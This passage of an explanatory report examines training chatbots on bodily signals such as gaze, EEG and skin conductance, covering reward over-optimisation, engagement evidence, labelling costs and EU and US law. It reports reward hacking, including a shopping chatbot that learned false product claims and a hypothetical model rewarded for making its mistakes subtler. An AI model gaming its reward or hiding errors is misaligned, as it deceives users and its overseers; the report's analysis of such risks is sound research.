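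More data allows more optimisation, but with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Allowing more change therefore helps only if there is enough data to support it. The researchers tested values of M from 600 to 300,000, and over that range √log M rises by only about 40%.

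The same pattern held with noisy labels, 33.6% of which were wrong, which is about the error rate of a gaze decoder. But the noise was random and mostly affected close comparisons, whereas a decoder is biased towards darker pictures or longer answers. The experiment also again used a reward model in place of people.

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, even after correcting for answer length. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

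### What each signal might reward

No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot on recorded bodily signals for long enough to show this rise and fall. The existing datasets may be too small. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and Chang and colleagues' dataset has 695. The predictions below are therefore inferences from how the signals behave.

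If a developer rewarded a long reading time per word, a model could increase its reward by using rare words and convoluted sentences. In Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' recordings, people spent longer on each word of the answers they rejected. Rewarding fast reading instead would favour short, familiar phrases, and perhaps text so empty that people skim it.

A model trained on total dwell time would be rewarded for anything that holds the eye, such as extra length, bold type or a striking face. Dwell time can also change with mood. In *Negative affect mediates the association between negative news exposure and eye-tracking measures*, 42 students watched negative news in one session and control news in another. After the negative news, they spent a larger share of their viewing time on pictures of food and alcohol, though the effect was only just significant (p = 0.041). A gloomy answer might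 therefore affect how long someone looks at the next one.

Rewarding arousal could lead a model to produce shocking content. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* lists experiments in which skin conductance rose in response to threatening news and rude political debates, but also to a favourite football team. A model trained to raise readers' skin conductance would use whichever kind of content was easiest to produce. Pupil size has the same weakness, and it also changes for many other reasons.

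Rewarding a model for activity in the brain's language areas wouldn't reliably favor good writing either. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* found that these areas responded as strongly to "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts" as to the sentence in its proper order. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* adds that the response is this strong only when readers can put the words back in order. Even so, the reward wouldn't discourage such scrambled sentences.

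### Evidence from social media

Recommender systems have learned from behaviour instead of stated preferences for years. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these systems to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill.

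One model treats a user as two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability p. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. An average session therefore contains 1/(1 − q) items that the thoughtful self wanted and p/(1 − p) that it didn't. Suppose a wanted item is worth 1.5, an unwanted one nothing, and the time spent on either would have been worth 1 elsewhere.

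| Platform | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.5, q = 0.9) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More worth seeing (q = 0.923) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 11 items to 14, but one leaves the user worse off and the other better off. If p rose to 0.9, the net value of a visit would be −4, and the thoughtful self would stop visiting. This could explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Dwell time on a chatbot's answer is just as ambiguous, because people may keep reading out of interest or because each paragraph ends with a teaser.

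*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences for 806 Twitter users. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, which included replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. For each user, the researchers collected the algorithm's top ten tweets and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

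The engagement-based algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than tweets shown in date order (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side (by 0.24). Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The participants were online workers, younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Most of the engagement consisted of deliberate actions, and only lingering on a tweet closely resembles gaze.

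Stated preferences also had problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' answers, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a larger pool might have given a better result.

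### Wanting and liking

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the urge to pursue it. He uses quotation marks to separate this urge, which a cue can trigger without any conscious goal, from an ordinary wish. Liking and "wanting" usually go together, but an addict may crave a drug long after it has stopped giving pleasure.

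Some of the evidence comes from injecting an opioid-like drug into the nucleus accumbens of rats. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, injections in one spot of about a cubic millimetre tripled the animals' pleasure reactions to sugar, while injections anywhere in the surrounding area made them eat two to eight times as much. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that changing dopamine levels affects how hard animals work for a reward but doesn't reliably change how much they enjoy it. Edmund Rolls disputes the need for two separate systems, arguing in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* that the same goal drives both the effort to get a reward and the emotion on receiving it.

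If Berridge is right, several of the signals may be closer to "wanting" than to liking. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes "wanting" as the quality that makes something grab attention, so it could easily affect where people look. The brain scans that helped forecast crowdfunding measured activity in the nucleus accumbens before anyone had seen the finished film, so they recorded anticipation. fMRI also doesn't show which chemical caused the activity. Facial muscles may be closer to liking, since researchers judge a rat's pleasure from its face, but nobody seems to have tested this distinction with AI outputs.

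People's reactions to chatbots can diverge in a similar way. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to make it friendlier for some people and more distant for others. In the first session, people rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, but people had become sadder when conversations ended, and this increase was larger with the friendlier chatbots.

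About 23% of participants became more attached to their chatbot while liking it less. Most of them would probably have done so with a distant chatbot too, because the friendly versions added only about one such person in every 23. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment by asking people, so they didn't directly observe the unconscious urge that Berridge describes.

When people want practical help, even an accurate measure of what they like can favour the wrong model. Kirk's participants found the friendly chatbots more engaging but no more helpful, so training on their enjoyment would have made the chatbot friendlier without making it more useful.

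### First reactions and considered judgements

A person's opinion can also change once they learn how an answer turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. An AI model played the customer and supplied the preference labels, straight after the conversation for one version and after a simulation of what happened next for the other. 200 people then used the chatbots to look for products that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again.

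| When the training labels were given | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings of the chatbots were almost identical, although one chatbot had learned to make false claims about the products. A sensor worn during the conversation would have recorded reactions from the same moment as those ratings. A click given too early has the same flaw, but a developer can ask for another a week later.

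A preference label for advice should therefore record the person's later judgement where possible. People in this experiment changed their ratings after learning new facts, so the experiment doesn't show that longer thought alone would have helped. The developer might also record a person's reaction as they learn the outcome, but by then asking them a simple question would usually be enough.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

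The customers who believed the false 8K claim had no objection to it, so no decoder could have detected one. Their eyes might have lingered on the good news, and their faces might have relaxed.

The brain does respond to some errors that people don't notice. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found in 2001 that when people moved their eyes the wrong way, the early dip in voltage appeared whether or not they noticed. But those people knew which way they were supposed to look, so their brains could compare the movement with the instruction. Someone who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine has nothing to compare a chatbot's wrong answer with.

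Training on error signals could therefore teach a model to make its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose readers notice 80% of obvious mistakes but only 20% of subtle ones. A model with obvious mistakes in 10% of its answers would trigger an error response with 8% of its answers. A model with subtle mistakes in 30% of its answers would trigger one with only 6%, so it would get a higher reward despite making three times as many mistakes. Clicks would be misleading in the same way. To correct this, the developer needs information that the reader doesn't have, such as an expert's check, a test of the code or the eventual outcome.

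### Are involuntary signals harder to fake?

Supporters of bodily signals can reasonably argue that people control a click completely but their sweat glands only partly. This argument applies poorly to gaze, because people can usually look wherever they choose. The other signals are harder to control, but research on lie detection shows that people can learn to distort them.

In *Mental and physical countermeasures reduce the accuracy of polygraph tests* (1994), Honts, Raskin and Kircher taught people to bite their tongues, press their toes to the floor or count backwards during the comparison questions. About half of those who used these methods beat the polygraph test. In 2004 Rosenfeld and colleagues tested an EEG method that measures the brain's response to familiar details of a crime. It identified 82% of guilty participants, but only 18% of those who had learned to make small secret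 responses to the irrelevant items. These responses tended to slow people's answers, which could help researchers detect the trick. In 2011 Ganis and colleagues reported that similar tricks cut the accuracy of an fMRI test from 100% to 33%.

Annotators have less reason to fool a sensor than suspects do, and carelessness is probably a more common problem than deception. Gaze tracking could help detect carelessness, because pressing a key at random takes a second, while faking the eye movements of reading two long answers takes almost as long as reading them. It would show that an annotator had probably looked at the answers, but not that their choice was honest.

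Bodily signals might also reveal doubts that people don't report. The best evidence comes from a 1978 study by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, which found that radiologists had looked for a long time at some of the lung nodules they failed to report. A long look at a sentence could likewise mark it for review. Gaze switching between images is weaker evidence, because it tracked confidence that people did report.

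Finally, wearing a sensor can change people's behaviour, though it might get around their wish to please the experimenter. Risko and Kingstone found in 2011 that people looked less at a provocative calendar when they wore an eye tracker they believed was on. Fridlund's film experiment showed that smiles also depend on company.

Researchers can sometimes check self-reports without a sensor. At the end of their experiment, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who did so had reported much more sadness about conversations ending (65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9), which suggests their answers weren't just politeness.

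## What do these recordings cost, and what does the law allow?

A label decoded from an annotator's brain activity costs many times more than a click, because it takes staff, equipment and set-up time. Sensors that people already own are cheaper, but some manufacturers don't let applications read their data. In the EU, the AI Act probably prohibits companies from using body measurements to infer whether paid annotators are satisfied, although they may do this with customers under certain conditions.

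### Equipment, time and lost data

The prices and set-up times in the table are rough typical figures. The hourly rates assume that people judge pictures without a break, taking 15 seconds per pair with gaze tracking, 12 seconds per picture with EEG, and 20 seconds per picture with fNIRS or fMRI. The fNIRS and fMRI time is longer so that the blood response has time to fade.

| Method | Equipment price | Set-up per person | Judgements per hour | Examples of losses |
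|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam gaze | Nothing extra on most laptops | 1–5 minutes | 240 pairs | 24 of 83 workers (Chang and colleagues) |
| Laboratory eye tracking | $5,000–40,000 | 2–10 minutes | 240 pairs | 10–16% of trials, including those that ran out of time (Pärnamets and colleagues) |
| EEG, 64 electrodes | $25,000–100,000 | 30–60 minutes | 300 pictures | The decoder failed for 2 of 7 people (Akinola and colleagues) |
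| fNIRS | $10,000–200,000 | 5–20 minutes | 180 pictures | 2 of 25 people (Santaniello and colleagues) |
| fMRI | Over $1 million, or $500–1,000 an hour to hire | 15–30 minutes | 180 pictures | Usually a few people per study, often because they moved their heads |

Some of the 24 crowd workers may have been careless rather than hard to track. The set-up times also exclude collecting the labelled examples that a decoder needs before it can work on a new person.

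### The price of one label

Suppose a developer wants to use EEG to decode people's satisfaction with pictures. Each session lasts two hours, including one hour for fitting the cap, calibrating the decoder and cleaning up. The equipment costs $40,000 and lasts 500 sessions.

| Item | Cost per session |
|---|---|
| Participant, 2 hours at $20 | $40 |
| Assistant, 2 hours at $30 | $60 |
| Share of the equipment | $80 |
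| Total | $180 |

In the remaining hour, the participant looks at 300 pictures. If a fifth of the recordings are unusable, 240 labels remain, at 75 cents each. Zhang and colleagues tested a decoder that was right 80.68% of the time. If such a decoder makes random errors, about 2.7 of its labels are needed to match one accurate label, so the equivalent of one accurate label costs about $2.

The same person could judge 300 pictures an hour at home by pressing a key, at about 7 cents a label. Lambert's estimate for a human label is higher, at roughly $1, probably because annotators usually have to read long answers. He estimates that a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Even if the EEG equipment were free, each decoded label would cost 42 cents before allowing for errors, about six times as much as a key press.

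Webcam gaze avoids most of these costs, but the developer still has to pay annotators to read. If a click costs $1 and the developer has to drop 24 of every 83 workers, each usable label costs $1.41. At 64% accuracy, it takes about 13 of them to match one accurate label, which costs about $18. If the readers are ordinary users, the developer doesn't pay for their time, because they read the answers anyway.

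### Sensors that people already own

Any app that has permission to use a laptop's camera can try to estimate gaze. On iPhones with a front depth camera, Apple's face-tracking software can give an app the direction of the person's eyes and measurements of how much they are smiling or lowering their eyebrows.

Headsets have better eye trackers because the cameras sit close to the eyes. On Apple's Vision Pro, released in 2024, people could select things by looking at them and pinching their fingers. Apps learned what a person had selected but not where they had looked beforehand. Meta's Quest Pro, released in 2022, let apps read gaze direction and facial expressions if the user agreed, but not the camera images.

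Companies also sell EEG headbands to the public. Outside apps can read the raw signal from Muse headbands, while Emotiv has charged extra for the raw signal from its own devices. But a Muse headband has only a few electrodes, so it may not match the 81% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues achieved with 64. Meta sells a muscle-sensing wristband with its Ray-Ban Display glasses, and the wristband could record a gesture that users make deliberately to show approval.

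### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article has no exception for consent, so an annotator's agreement doesn't make a prohibited system legal.

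The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, an explanatory note that guides how courts read the definition, lists satisfaction, excitement and amusement as examples of emotions. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) interpret the ban on inferring emotions at work broadly. Biometric data include eye tracking, heartbeats, EEG and the way someone types, so mouse movements might count too. A workplace can be virtual, and the ban protects contractors and self-employed people as well as employees, so freelancers who label chatbot answers at home are probably covered. Developers can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude.

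It is less clear whether judging one answer better than another is an emotion. Someone can judge that an answer has fewer errors without feeling anything about it. The table shows how the law probably applies to different uses with paid annotators.

| Use | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding satisfaction with a picture from EEG | Prohibited | Recital 18 lists satisfaction |
| Measuring arousal from sweating or pupil size | Prohibited | The guidelines give detecting students' "emotional arousal" as a prohibited example |
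| Predicting a choice, or doubt about it, from gaze | Unclear | A choice or a doubt may not be an emotion |
| Checking that someone looked at both answers | Allowed | The guidelines allow gaze tracking in online exams if it doesn't infer emotions |
| Detecting tiredness | Allowed | Recital 18 excludes fatigue |
| Recognising a deliberate pinch | Allowed | The system detects a gesture, not a feeling |

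Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans inferring emotions at work, but a developer could describe a predicted choice as an intention instead of an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the article mentions only emotions, so inferring intentions at work may be legal. The European Commission and the Dutch data-protection authority read the ban as covering both.

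The same analysis raises a bigger objection to the Commission's broad reading. EU data-protection law counts data as biometric only if they can identify someone or confirm their identity, and under recital 14 of the AI Act, the Act's term "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of that law. If courts applied this narrower definition, many systems that infer emotions but can't identify anyone would fall outside the ban. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

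The exceptions are unlikely to help a developer. The European Commission limits safety reasons to protecting life and health, so wanting to train a safer chatbot probably wouldn't qualify. It also expects employers to consider less intrusive methods, and a key press is an obvious one. Its guidelines do allow a call centre to use emotion recognition to train its staff, provided the results can't affect their jobs. But that example concerns training the people whose emotions the system reads, so it may not extend to training a model, even if that is just as harmless to them. The Act also exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research, so it may treat a university experiment with paid participants differently from commercial labelling.

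*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the ban on emotion inference unchanged and added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

### Users who aren't at work

A chatbot company may infer its customers' emotions, but the Act classes systems that do this as high-risk. Such systems carry duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The law firm Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Companies must also tell people that the system is operating, and the Act separately prohibits harmful manipulation.

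The same chatbot could become illegal if an employer required staff to use it. The European Commission gives a similar example of a language-learning app that detects emotions. People may choose to use the app themselves, but a school may not require its students to use it.

Data-protection law applies whether or not the person is at work. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a gaze recording used only to predict choices is usually ordinary personal data. The developer needs a legal basis for using it, such as consent, and may not freely reuse it for other purposes. If the recording reveals information about a person's health, stricter rules apply, and the developer will usually need explicit consent. Regulators tend to doubt that workers can consent freely, because they might lose their jobs if they refuse.

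Ordinary data-protection rules can be enough to stop emotion recognition. In 2022 Hungary's regulator ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the regulator did so without explicitly classifying the recordings as biometric data.

### Neural data in the United States

US law varies by state. In July 2026, Pluribus News counted five states with neural-data laws. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but it still needed the governor's signature.

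| State | Year passed | What counts as neural data |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if used to identify people |
| California | 2024 | Measurements of either system, but not inferences from non-neural information |
| Connecticut | 2025 | Measurements of the central nervous system, whether or not they identify people |
| Montana | 2025 | Measurements of either system, but not information from downstream physical signs |
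| Vermont | 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves in the rest of the body. Colorado's condition matters because a developer who collects preferences doesn't need to identify anyone from their EEG. Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) notes that Connecticut's definition is broader in this respect. Montana has the most detailed rules, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), and requires express consent to collect the data and to use them in research or marketing.

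These definitions fit preference labels poorly. A nerve conduction study measures a peripheral nerve directly, so its results probably count as neural data in Montana, even though they don't show what a person prefers. Gaze probably doesn't count there because it is a physical movement, even though it can predict a choice. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some newer bills would exclude information derived from behaviour, while others would include it, which could bring gaze within the law.

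In some US states, paid annotators may also have less protection than users, whereas in the EU they have more. Colorado's and Connecticut's privacy acts don't count people acting as workers as consumers, though California's does. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), the source for Vermont's definition, describes a law that applies to companies with neural data from as few as 3,000 consumers. A company with a successful chatbot could easily pass that number if it collected neural data from users through a headband.

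Medical privacy law protects brain recordings made in a clinic but not those made with devices people buy themselves. The state laws partly extend protection to these recordings. KFF Health News describes a Colorado doctor who noticed that people could buy the brain-recording devices his epilepsy patients used, but without the protection they would have in a clinic. He suggested the state's law to a legislator.

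### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 12 November 2025. It covers devices from design to disposal but isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. A brochure from UNESCO's national commissions mentions both neural data and "other data that may be used to infer mental states", a phrase broad enough to include gaze.

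According to ITEdgeNews' *Ethics of Neurotechnology*, the recommendation warns against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity at work and advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people. Labeling answers is a different purpose from monitoring productivity, but an employer could use the same recordings of annotators for both.

### Consenting to an involuntary signal

Annotators know what they disclose when they press a key, but when they agree to wear sensors, they can't choose what the recording reveals about them. An EEG may contain signs of epilepsy, and eye movements can change with neurological conditions and some drugs. Images of the iris can identify a person, and researchers have also identified people from their EEG.

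The content on the screen can make a label sensitive too. A decoder that records someone's pleasure at an answer praising a politician also records something about their political opinions. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act bans systems that sort people by biometric data to infer traits such as their politics or sexual orientation, but the European Commission says the ban applies only where that is the system's objective. False inferences can also do harm. In de Winter's replication, line drawings of naked men and naked women widened the pupils of both sexes, so anyone who inferred sexual orientation from those recordings would often have been wrong.

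A developer could reduce the risk by decoding the signal on the person's device, sending only the label and deleting the recording. The app could also show people each decoded label and let them block it. But anyone who checks and approves a label has given explicit feedback, which the developer could have asked for without recording them. Withdrawing consent is harder after training, because deleting a label doesn't remove its effect on the model.

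### People for whom the sensors work badly

EEG electrodes need contact with the scalp, which thick, tightly curled or braided hair can prevent. Dark hair and skin absorb some of the light that fNIRS depends on. Eye trackers can work poorly for people with strong glasses, drooping eyelids or eyes that don't point in the same direction. People with pacemakers, certain metal implants or severe claustrophobia often can't have an fMRI scan.

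Leaving these people out can reverse the result. Suppose 70% of users belong to a group in which 55% prefer answer A, and the other 30% belong to a group in which 30% prefer A. Overall, 47.5% prefer A, so most prefer B. If the sensor fails for two-thirds of the smaller group, 51.9% of the remaining people prefer A. Counting each remaining member of the smaller group three times would correct this, but only if they prefer A at the same rate as the members the sensor missed.

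Even if everyone stays in the data, people whose preferences are decoded less accurately have less influence on the result. If the errors are random, a group's measured lead for one of two answers shrinks to 60% of its true size when the decoder is 80% accurate, and to 20% when it is 60% accurate. A reward model trained on these labels would give each person in the 60% accuracy group a third of the influence of someone in the 80% group, unless the developer measured accuracy separately for each group and corrected for the difference.
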